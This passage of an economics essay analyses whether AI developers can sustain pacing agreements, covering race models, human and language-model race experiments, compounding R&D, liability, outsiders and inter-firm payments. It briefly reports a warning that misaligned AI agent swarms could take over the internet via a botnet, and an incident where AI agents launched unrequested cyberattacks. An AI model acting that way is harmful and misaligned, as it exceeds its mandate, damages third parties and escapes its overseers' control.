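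A lower hazard shortens the tolerable lag for two reasons. Retaliation is a weaker punishment, since an open race is worth 0.385 at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.345 at 0.9. A breach is also more attractive, because a firm that runs ahead of the safety threshold puts its own future at less risk. Once the hazard reaches 1, racing is so dangerous that a firm would keep pacing alongside a pacing rival even if nobody could discover a breach.

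The model assumes that both firms have the same correct view of the danger, whereas real developers disagree about it. A developer's temptation to breach the agreement depends on the hazard it believes in. If A puts the hazard at 0.6 and B puts it at 0.9, inspectors have to discover a breach by A within 0.09 time units but can take up to 0.61 to discover one by B. They should therefore watch the less worried developer more closely. If A puts the hazard below 0.5, no inspection is fast enough. Good news about safety could also make closer inspection necessary, by making a developer less afraid of a disaster.

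Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through embedded evaluators. This follows from the formula because B(L) always rises with the lag. But unless the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the result also depends on the rival racing forever after discovering the breach. If the defector expected a quick return to pacing, the tolerable lag would be shorter.

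### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, models a harsher kind of pause, in which a firm that stops developing can never start again. The risk also differs, because it comes only from further development. Once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep selling what they have built.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that they are both rational, there is an upper limit to how far they will develop the technology. This limit is the point at which a firm would stop even if it always believed its rival was about to freeze its own technology at the current level. Such a firm overestimates what it can gain by continuing, but it would still stop once the hazard exceeded the proportional gain in profit from further development. When two real firms reach that point, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and want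 to stop too, so neither has a reason to continue.

There is also a lower limit, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. In one example, the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and better technology lowers their costs. The lower limit is 0.511 and the upper limit is 0.588, so rivalry can advance the technology only about 15 percent beyond the lower limit. The firms have little need for a contract when each can see the other stop and neither can resume development.

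This argument fails if developers can resume after a pause, as real ones can. Fudenberg and Koh point out that threats to resume could drive the firms past the upper limit, though the same threats could also make them stop earlier. If the danger persists after everyone has stopped, a firm compares its gain with the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard (r + λ), rather than with the hazard itself. With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard growing by 0.1 per unit of time, this ratio is 0.5 when the hazard is 0.1 but only 0.1 when the hazard is 0.9. A firm that could raise its profit at a rate of 0.3 would stop in the first case and carry on in the second, because it already expects to lose everything soon and a little more danger makes little difference to it. In the later model, by contrast, more danger favors restraint, because safety research eventually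 catches up and so the firms have a reason to wait.

If news of a stop arrives late, a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. When the news is too slow, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the limit on this delay for an example in which r is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and the hazard is 1. Endless racing is an equilibrium if news takes more than 15 time units to arrive on average. If it takes less, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. By the same formula, a hazard of 0.6 lowers the limit to 7 time units, so here too a smaller danger requires faster detection.

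Even when news travels fast, the firms keep racing for a while, because each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. Faster news reduces what a firm gains by holding out, and the resulting extra development shrinks roughly in proportion to the average lag in news.

### Trust and the drawback of faster monitoring

A developer may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting each firm be either rational or "crazy", where a crazy firm races forever. How much the firms trust each other, meaning how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational, then determines what can happen. At moderate detection speeds, there are three zones:

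- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that never ends.
- With medium trust, two rational firms may stop together at once, but they may also race forever.
- With high trust, stopping together remains possible. A firm would also stop first if it thought its rival too likely to hold out, which limits the probability of an endless race.

In the example with a hazard of 1 and an average lag of 2, the boundaries are at about a 9 percent and a 17 percent chance that the rival is rational. This little trust is enough because each firm can expect 10 per unit of current profit if both stop, but only about 1.18 if both race.

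At some levels of trust, faster detection at first makes a joint stop impossible, although one would expect it to make stopping easier. The table shows what a rational firm can expect when it believes there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is also rational. The payoffs follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Average lag | Stop together on an agreed date | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
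|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a lag of 4, a firm does better to stop on the agreed date than to wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped, because waiting would mean a long period of dangerous racing. With a lag of 1, each firm does better to wait for the other, so neither stops. Stopping first is also worse than racing forever, so the only equilibrium is an endless race. With a lag of 0.5, stopping first is better than racing forever, because a rational rival will soon follow.

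According to Fudenberg and Koh's figures, the agreed stop fails when the average lag falls below about 2.3, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56. Even then, two rational firms might race forever. The model limits the probability of this to about 90 percent at a lag of 0.5, and to about 30 percent with immediate detection.

In the later paper, a shorter detection lag always makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms begin in a pact that both are keeping and faster detection only makes a breach less attractive. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms have yet to stop, and faster detection tempts each to wait for the other to stop first. The problem is probably less severe for real developers. A developer that could resume its work would lose far less by stopping first than a firm that had to stop forever. Developers could also slow down in small steps, taking each step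 only after inspectors had confirmed the previous one.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team decides only once how much safety to give up for speed. In this model, the danger can grow with the number of teams, the hostility between them and how much they know about each other. Because teams cannot respond to what a rival does later, the model cannot show whether a safety agreement would last.

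A firm may still gain by committing first. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes research in which a firm that can credibly promise to move more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too. A firm would gain little from this promise if its rival would never slow down.

### People in an AI race

The firms in these models never miscalculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar situation. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a new technology.

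In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both played safe and 2 points if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which the players split if they were tied.

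A player who won or tied for first place could still lose everything earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions: that the level of risk would affect how often people played unsafe, and that people's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither. Unsafe play was about equally common at 60 and 90 percent, the two levels they had planned to compare. (They added the 10 percent group later.)

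The rules may explain why the higher risk made no difference. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always play safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and gets 110.4 points, but has a small chance of losing them. That player averages 103 points when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 99 when it is 90 percent, so the incentive to make the first unsafe move is almost the same in both groups. A smaller prize for winning might have made the level of risk matter more.

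When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had done so. In the most detailed analyses, for a player who was level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had played unsafe. People who started with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later.

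The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. This link was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern was different for players who had just made an unsafe move. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these results are exploratory and do not establish causes, since every choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

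A player who is behind in this game also has a simple reason to take risks, because the setback can strike only a player who finishes first or ties for first. Such a player risks nothing by playing unsafe unless it catches up, and if it catches up it gets at least half the prize. An AI developer that is behind has no such protection from a disaster that would hit the whole industry. The experiment may show mainly that people understood this part of the rules.

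The players' tendency to copy each other matters more for a pact. A trigger strategy deters a breach only if the other side responds to it, and these participants apparently did. But the same habit could start a race if one developer mistook a rival's permitted project for a breach and broke the pact in response.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. Human players chose it 56 percent of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54 percent.

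Even where the averages were similar, people's choices ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while most of the models kept to a few patterns. Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four types, and 99 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fit the most cautious type. The rival's last move best predicted the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but for GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the players.

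Being behind had no consistent effect on the models either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the instructions gave it one of the two most risk-seeking of six attitudes, it played unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

A model that gives sensible-looking answers may not even be following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22.2 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 16.7 percent. The wording also affected its choices. When the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", the story told around the game changed the model's choices if P stood for safe, but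 not if Q did. Larger models may keep track of the race much better, but anyone who wanted to predict a negotiation between developers by having language models play them would first have to show that the outcome did not depend on the choice of model or on such details of wording.

Experiments of this kind can test assumptions about how players respond to one another, and they may show that a rule tempts people more than its designer expected. They are weaker evidence about companies, because a developer's decisions involve executives, boards and investors who have far more at stake than a participant who plays for a few minutes. How a developer's profits depend on its capability is also an empirical question.

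The participants in these races also could not make an agreement, pay each other or hide a move, and each risked only their own earnings. To test whether a pact lasts, researchers would have to let the players agree on terms, expose them all to the same disaster and delay the news of a breach. They could then vary the delay, or pay some pairs on a schedule such as an IDP, and see which pairs kept their agreement. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest some steps in this direction, including experiments with monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns.

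## How real developers' payoffs depart from the model

A and B had to know what each would earn at every date, both under the pact and in a race, to draw up their payment schedule. Those figures were given in the example, but real developers would have to estimate them, and several of the model's assumptions about payoffs are false or doubtful in their industry. Most of these departures make a pact harder to keep, some make it easier, and others leave the parties unable to tell whether the time-consistency condition holds.

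### Leads that feed on themselves

In the model, a party's total payoff is the sum of its stage payoffs, and a lead gained in one period affects later periods only by changing racing values. This still holds when capabilities compound, because a racing value can depend on anything that happened earlier. But the effect may be much larger than in the example, because if a developer uses its models to do research, being ahead this year also makes its research faster next year.

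Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the role of AI on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work reached full autonomy. A rival might hesitate to base payments on a figure that a company's own models produced.

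The share of work that AI leads is also different from the speed of progress, which METR tried to measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

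A lead that outlasts the pact could greatly increase the deposit needed to deter a breach. In the running example, a secret breach in period 2 earns A 3 more than complying, so any deposit above 3 deters it. If the breach also gives A a lead that brings in an extra 1 a year for five years, the deposit has to exceed 8. If the lead is instead worth 1 in the first year and doubles every year after that, it brings in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 over the same five years, and the deposit has to exceed 34, which is more than A and B together earn from the whole pact.

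However, a growing lead in capability may not bring a growing lead in income. A Financial Times story from August, linked by Willison (2026), reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. If most customers are content with a good-enough model, the doubling in this example is too pessimistic.

Compounding also makes it more important to sign early. While A and B are level, either could fall far behind, so a cautious developer would give up something to avoid that. Once A is well ahead and its lead is growing by itself, B has little to threaten it with.

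A pact could also slow the compounding directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI, and Anthropic has adopted a short version as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI was fully improving itself, and six waits of 14 days add up to only 12 weeks. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, citing Reuters). Six such waits would add 12 to 18 months, which seems a more serious delay, but a longer wait also gives a defector a larger head start.

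The strength of the compounding would be hard to check while a pact is in force. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on pacing. Measurements taken during a pact would therefore not directly show how fast A could move after leaving it, and A's racing value depends on that speed. The companies also control what outsiders can measure. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped that part midway.

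### A prize of unknown size

The example treats each period's earnings as known, but AI companies' incomes have been very hard to predict. OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. By July 2026 it had reached $65 billion, according to Financial Times figures that Willison collected. The two companies may not count revenue in the same way, but a payment schedule based on revenue at the end of 2025 would have treated OpenAI as the stronger party and been badly out of date by July.

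Current profit is an even worse guide to a developer's payoff from racing. OpenAI runs at a large loss, and if that loss were its whole payoff, it should be glad to stop. Its investors evidently expect to make their money later. Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it has also told investors of a potential market of $30 trillion, more than 400 times its annualized revenue in July. Most of the value of staying in the race therefore seems to come from the chance of enormous profits later, and a company's accounts don't show how large that chance is.

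Two developers can honestly disagree about such a prize. At period 2, A and B can earn a total of 22 by keeping their pact, or 18 by racing (12 for A and 6 for B). If one of them will also win a prize of 20 at the end whether or not they race, and they can agree to share it if they keep the pact, both totals rise by 20 and the pact is still worth 4 more than the race. But each developer judges the race by its own estimate of its chances. If A thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning and B thinks it has a 50 percent chance, A wants at least 12 + 15 = 27 to keep the pact and B wants at least 6 + 10 = 16. These demands total 43, but the pact brings in only 42, so no split satisfies both.

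If two developers are overconfident enough about winning, no division of the prize can satisfy both, although they could reach a deal if they agreed on the odds. With a prize of 20, a deal is possible only if the chances they give themselves add up to no more than 120 percent. With a prize of 200, the limit is 102 percent. So the larger the prize, the less overconfidence it takes to destroy the pact, and people who run AI companies are probably more confident than most. Shared safety testing could reduce the problem by showing each developer how good the other's models are, but it would reveal much less about research that has not yet produced a model.

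### Learning the payoffs along the way

Petrosian's games with dynamic updating allow for some of this ignorance, because the players see payoffs only up to a moving horizon. At each update, the players work out an IDP for the whole period they can see, but they make its payments only until the next update, when they discard the rest and work out a new one.

The path the players take therefore consists of the first parts of many short plans, as does the payment schedule. Petrosian calls this path a conditionally cooperative trajectory. The payments always add up to what the players earn, and he reports a proof that the resulting solution is strongly time-consistent.

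Suppose that in a race from the first day, A would earn 4 in every period and B would earn 4, 3 and 3, which matches their racing values of 12 and 10. At signing, they can see only two periods ahead. Over those periods, the pact earns 18 in total, while a race would earn A 8 and B 7. An equal split of the surplus gives A 9.5 and B 8.5. For period 2 alone, the pact earns 10 and a race would earn each of them 4, so each should have 5 left to receive at that point. A's first payment is therefore 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, and B's is 3.5.

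A year later they can see period 3 as well, and the rest of the calculation is the same as with full information.

| What A and B know | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from the start | 2 and 6 | 5 and 5 | 9 and 3 | 16 and 14 |
| Two periods at a time | 4.5 and 3.5 | 5 and 5 | 9 and 3 | 18.5 and 11.5 |

As far as they can see, both developers do better at every date by staying in the agreement. But B ends up with 2.5 less than it would have had with full information. On the original schedule, A paid in advance for the bargaining strength it would have in period 3. Here neither developer foresees that strength, so B cannot ask to be paid for it. The strong time consistency is relative to a solution built from short-sighted bargains, and that solution can be quite different from what the developers would have agreed on with more information.

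Two developers that are equally advanced and equally uncertain about what lies ahead might accept this, since either could get lucky. A developer that suspected its rival of having a large order of chips on the way would not, and would want the rival to disclose such plans or put up a reserve against unforeseen gains.

Even this model may assume too much foresight, because it requires the parties to agree on the payoffs within the horizon. Those payoffs can be hard to predict. Anthropic's revenue run rate, for example, rose about sevenfold in the seven months after the end of 2025. If developers cannot forecast one year ahead, they will have to settle for approximate payments and leave each other a wide margin for error.

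### When one developer is in more of a hurry

A developer that has to repay a loan or pay for reserved chips by a certain date needs the cash in time, while one with a rich parent company can wait. A publicly traded company may also feel pressure to show growth every quarter, although it is hard to predict how the market will react to a slowdown. When Anthropic announced the 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85, Parekh reports. The week before, they had dipped below their initial offering price of $83. So a short delay did not frighten investors, but one morning's price is weak evidence of how they would react to a year of lost growth.

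A payment schedule that works in the model can fail if the developers are not equally patient. Developer A's scheduled payments are 2, 5 and 9. If A has a discount factor of 0.5, they are worth 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75 at signing. Racing from the first day would earn A 4 in each of the three periods, which is worth 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so A refuses to sign.

If B is the impatient developer, the same schedule still works. B's payments of 6, 5 and 3 are worth 9.25 to it, while racing is worth only 6.25. An IDP tends to pay late to the developer whose racing position will improve, because that developer needs a reason to stay, but late payments are a weak incentive if that developer is impatient. Unequal discounting therefore hurts a pact if the rising developer is impatient and may even help if the declining one is.

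If A is impatient and B does not discount, raising A's first payment from 2 to 3 is enough. A's payments are then worth 7.75 at signing, and both developers still do better by staying at every later date. But both could gain from rearranging the payments. If they moved 2 from A's last payment to its first, A would gain 1.5 in present value and B would lose nothing, so A could share the gain with B. A would then get only 7 by staying in period 3, but 8 by racing, so it would leave. The developers have to give up this gain to keep the pact time-consistent.

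There is also no longer an obvious way to split the surplus equally. A payment of 1 in period 3 is worth 0.25 to A at signing and 1 to B, so the size of the joint payoff depends on whose discounting one uses. In one solution that Marín-Solano reviews, the parties give up fixed, equal weights in the joint plan. Each party's weight is instead its bargaining power divided by its current gain from cooperating, which protects whichever party is closest to leaving. If A gains 1 and B gains 4, and they are equally powerful, A's payoffs count four times as much as B's when they choose what to do next.

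It also relies on the threat of ending cooperation forever. Marín-Solano describes another version in which the parties expect to negotiate again almost immediately, but this version no longer guarantees that each does at least as well as in a race.

### Harm to people outside the companies

The developers' payoffs leave out most of the damage a race might do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Damage of $300 billion would be more than four times Anthropic's annualized revenue in July. A developer could not pay that out of its income, so other people would bear most of the loss even if a court held the developer liable.

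This can cause a pact to fail even when society would be better off with it. In the hopeless case from earlier, A's racing value at period 2 was 17 and B's was 6, so racing was worth 23 to the two of them together and the pact only 22. Suppose the race also carries a 2 percent chance of an accident that causes 300 in total harm. The expected harm is 6, so society is better off by 5 if the pact holds. The developers will keep it only if they expect to bear at least 50 of the 300 themselves, because 2 percent of 50 is 1, which is what they would otherwise gain by racing.

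Stricter liability would help only as far as the developers can pay. If A and B together own only 40, an accident cannot cost them more than 40, and the pact fails even under a law that makes them liable for all the damage. Mandatory insurance works differently because the premium is due whether or not there is an accident. An insurer that expected to pay out 300 with a probability of 2 percent would have to charge at least 6. Racing would then bring in no more than 17, and the pact would be better by at least 5. But nobody knows the true probability, so insurers might refuse to cover such accidents or cover only small ones.

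Developers may also care about the public for its own sake. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In this example, A and B would keep the pact if they gave the public's losses just one sixth the weight of their own. But a rival cannot easily verify such a motive, and a pact that depended on it would last only as long as the people in charge had that motive.

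In some accidents, though, a large part of the harm would fall on the developers. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. After a worse incident, customers and governments might well turn against the whole industry.

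Suppose the race carries a 10 percent chance of an accident that costs A and B 10 each in lost business, instead of the accident that mostly hurts the public. The value of racing falls from 17 to 16 for A and from 6 to 5 for B. Racing is now worth a combined 21 to them, so the pact's total of 22 is enough to keep both in. B would even have a reason to pay for A's caution.

But customers might instead blame only the company at fault. If an accident at A shifted 10 worth of business from A to B, the racing values would be 16 and 7, and the race would again be worth 23. B would then have less reason to want A to be careful. There is some evidence that one company's trouble spreads to others, at least when governments step in. In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together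 Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. A disaster on the scale Amodei describes would probably hurt every company, whereas after a small accident customers could switch to a competitor.

### Developers outside the pact

The model so far includes only developers that signed the agreement. In reality, Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could continue at full speed while the signatories slowed down. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposes that companies in democratic countries coordinate with one another and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The heads of several American companies endorsed pacing in September, but Parekh noted that neither the US nor the Chinese government took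 it up. The White House has since, however, taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

On this view, the members' lead limits how long they can hold back. If they are six months ahead and slow to half speed while an outsider continues at their original speed, the outsider catches up after a year. If they stop completely, it catches up after six months. An outsider that advances partly by copying the members' models would take longer, because it would have less to copy.

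How much this matters depends on how useful a lead is. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would have to be in, how long it would have to last, and why a slightly better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy or alliances. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which matters more than a few months of research. The United States would keep that compute during a slowdown and, as AI improved, could use more of it to run AI researchers and workers. He discusses several ways this could go wrong. For example, China might pool its compute while American companies could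 not, or export controls on chips might fail.

A nine-to-one advantage is less reassuring if a frontier model needs little compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites Kaplan's statement that Anthropic used no more than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If a chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, about 32,000 chips could do that in three months. BackslashN worries that plans for international agreements assume inspectors can find every computing cluster large enough to matter, when smaller, unmonitored clusters may now be sufficient. Vladimir Nesov replies that the statement covers only most of the year's models, and that the strongest may have used more.

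An outsider would also need to know how to train such a model, and 32,000 chips are not enough if Anthropic's efficiency comes from secret methods. But secret methods tend to spread, and a pact allows more time for that. The figures suggest that American developers could slow down for a while without losing their advantage in research and deployment, but could not count on high costs to keep others from building models as capable as today's.

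### The example with a third developer

Suppose a developer, C, stays outside the pact and never slows down. The numbers are again invented. While A and B hold back, C improves its models and takes some of their customers, so their joint earnings in periods 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 8 and 7 instead of 8, 10 and 12. If A and B raced, C would compete with them too, which lowers each of their racing values by 1 at every date.

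| Start of period | Left to earn under the pact, without C | Left to earn under the pact, with C outside | Racing values of A and B, with C | Surplus with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 23 | 11 and 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 22 | 15 | 11 and 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 7 and 1 | −1 |

At signing, A and B still expect to earn more from the pact than from an immediate race. From period 2 onward, they would earn more by racing, and no payments between them can change that. Their best plan is to cooperate for one period and then race, which earns them 8 + 16 = 24. A one-year pact would therefore be time-consistent, but a three-year pact would not.

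A and B might do better to pay C to join them, if the law let them. Suppose C gains less from continuing to race than A and B lose, because part of their loss goes to customers as lower prices. If C gains 1 in period 2 and 4 in period 3, A and B can pay it those amounts and keep 8, 9 and 8 for themselves. The surplus is then 5 at signing, 1 at period 2 and 0 at period 3, so the pact can barely last, and even a small unfavorable surprise would end it.

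### Which partial pacts are stable

Economists who study environmental treaties have a test for agreements that not everyone joins. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving while the others kept the treaty and adjusted to its departure (internal stability), and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability).

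To see how the test works, take three identical developers with these invented payoffs for one period:

| Members of the pact | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 9 |
| Two | 3.5 | 6 | 13 |
| Three | 5 | – | 15 |

A pact of all three earns the highest total payoff, 15, but it is not stable. A member that leaves raises its own payoff from 5 to 6, because the other two still do better by holding back together than by racing. A pact of two is stable, because a member that left would end the pact and drop from 3.5 to 3, and the outsider would lose 1 by joining. The developers therefore end up with a pact of two and a total of 13.

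The other two members could threaten to race if the third left. That would hold the full pact together, since a leaver would get 3 instead of 6. But carrying out the threat would reduce their own payoffs from 3.5 to 3, so the third developer has good reason not to believe it. B's reluctance to punish A for a secret breach raised the same problem.

The main result of Barrett's model is that a self-enforcing treaty can have many members only when full cooperation would gain them little compared with no cooperation. When the potential gains are large, staying out while others do the work is too attractive.

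In one respect, a pact may be easier to sustain among AI developers than among countries that pollute. Every country's emissions add to the total, but if the danger from AI depends mainly on the most advanced developer, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, an outsider that is far behind adds little to it. Such an outsider would probably also earn less than 6 by staying out. If it earned less than 5, it would rather be a member, and the pact of all three would be stable. An outsider can earn more while the others hold back if training is cheap, and less if chips are scarce.

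## Payments between developers and competition law

In the running example, A gives B 3 in period 1 and B gives A 3 in period 3. The theory assumes these payments are money. Real developers might prefer to pay in chips or technology, and competition law may keep them from paying each other at all.

Both sides have to agree on the value of a payment, and the payer should be able to get it back if the recipient breaks the pact. The payment also shouldn't speed up the recipient's work on capabilities, especially in the later periods. An IDP makes its later payments to the developer whose racing position improves, so the recipient will often be the leader. If the danger depends mainly on the most advanced developer, a payment that helps the leader advance increases the danger the pact is meant to reduce.

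### Forms of payment

| Payment | Can both agree on its value? | Can the payer recover it after a breach? | Does it speed up the recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | Yes | Yes, until the agent releases it | Only indirectly |
| Compute | Roughly, from rental prices | Only the unused part | Yes |
| Access to models | Hardly | Only future access | Yes |
| Technology licenses | With difficulty | Patent rights yes, know-how no | Usually |
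| Share of revenue | The percentage, but not the amount | Only future payments | Only indirectly |
| Safety research | Hardly | No | Sometimes |

Cash is the best form of payment. Developer A could spend it on research, but the pact already limits what A may train, and A could probably raise 3 from investors anyway.

Compute has a market price, but it is also what A would need in a race. Suppose B gives A chips worth 3 at the start of period 3. If A can keep them after leaving the pact, it gets 8 + 3 = 11 by racing and 6 + 3 = 9 by staying, so the payment gives it no reason to stay. B would have to rent the chips to A week by week and stop if it discovered a breach. Restricting the chips to safety work would help less than it seems, because A could then move its own chips from safety work to research.

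If B instead let A use its best internal model, A would keep whatever code and ideas it had gained even after B closed the account. A might not want access by period 3 anyway, since B probably has the weaker model by then. Licenses raise a similar problem, because A would still know a training method after losing the right to use a patent. B also cannot take back safety research it has shared, and some of that research makes models more useful as well as safer. A developer that fears a disaster at its rival has good reason to share safety research even without a pact, so promising to share it gives the rival little extra reason to stay in the pact.

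A payment set as a share of revenue can handle unexpected earnings better than a fixed sum. Suppose B earns only 4 in period 3 instead of 6, and the racing values stay at 8 for A and 2 for B. If B owes a fixed 3, it keeps 1 and would rather race. If it owes half of what it earns, it keeps 2 and A gets 6 + 2 = 8, which is just enough to keep both in the agreement. But A then profits from B's sales, so it has less reason to compete for B's customers.

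### When nothing can change hands

If payoffs are not transferable, A and B cannot divide the pact's joint payoff of 30 between them. They can only choose who slows down, when and by how much. These terms determine each developer's stream of earnings, and each stream must meet the weaker time-consistency condition on its own.

Suppose shared testing costs each developer 3 in period 1 and 3 in period 3, mostly in staff time and delayed releases, and that the earnings in the example are net of these costs. A could do all of the testing in period 1 and B all of it in period 3, instead of splitting the work equally.

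| Period | Testing costs of A and B | A and B earn | Still to come at the start | Racing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 0 | 2 and 6 | 16 and 14 | 12 and 10 |
| 2 | As before | 5 and 5 | 14 and 8 | 12 and 6 |
| 3 | 0 and 6 | 9 and 3 | 9 and 3 | 8 and 2 |

These payoffs are the same as in the IDP, although no money has changed hands. But the swap works this well only because testing costs the same whoever does it. In practice, B's engineers would know A's models less well than A's staff do, and a delay may hurt the leader more than it helps its rival.

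Suppose a developer must spend 3 to save the other a cost of 2. A then earns 2, 5 and 8 over the three periods, and B earns 5, 5 and 3. The pact still holds at every date, but only barely in period 3, when A gets 8 whether it stays or races. The totals are 15 for A and 13 for B, so the swaps have used up 2 of the original surplus of 8.

If B has to give up more than 2 for every 1 that A gains, no arrangement of the burdens will keep both in the pact for the third period. A needs 2 more than the 6 it would otherwise earn in that period, and B can give up at most 4 before it prefers to race. They could still agree to a two-period pact with equal testing and race afterwards. That would bring A 18 and B 10, which is no more than B would get by racing from the start.

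Petrosyan's stricter condition is harder to meet. Developers without a common currency can still use the Nash bargaining solution. At the rate of 3 for 2, that rule would have B give up 3.25 over the rest of the pact if applied at period 2, but 3.5 in period 3 alone if applied at period 3. To satisfy both, A would have to take over some of B's work in period 2, and B would have to do the same for A a year later. Each exchange wastes effort, so the developers could not reach the payoffs that the rule selects at period 2.

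An escrow agent also can't hold a year of testing work as a deposit. If A does B's share of the testing in period 1 and B does A's share carelessly in period 3, A has no deposit to claim and can't recover the effort it spent.

### What US law allows

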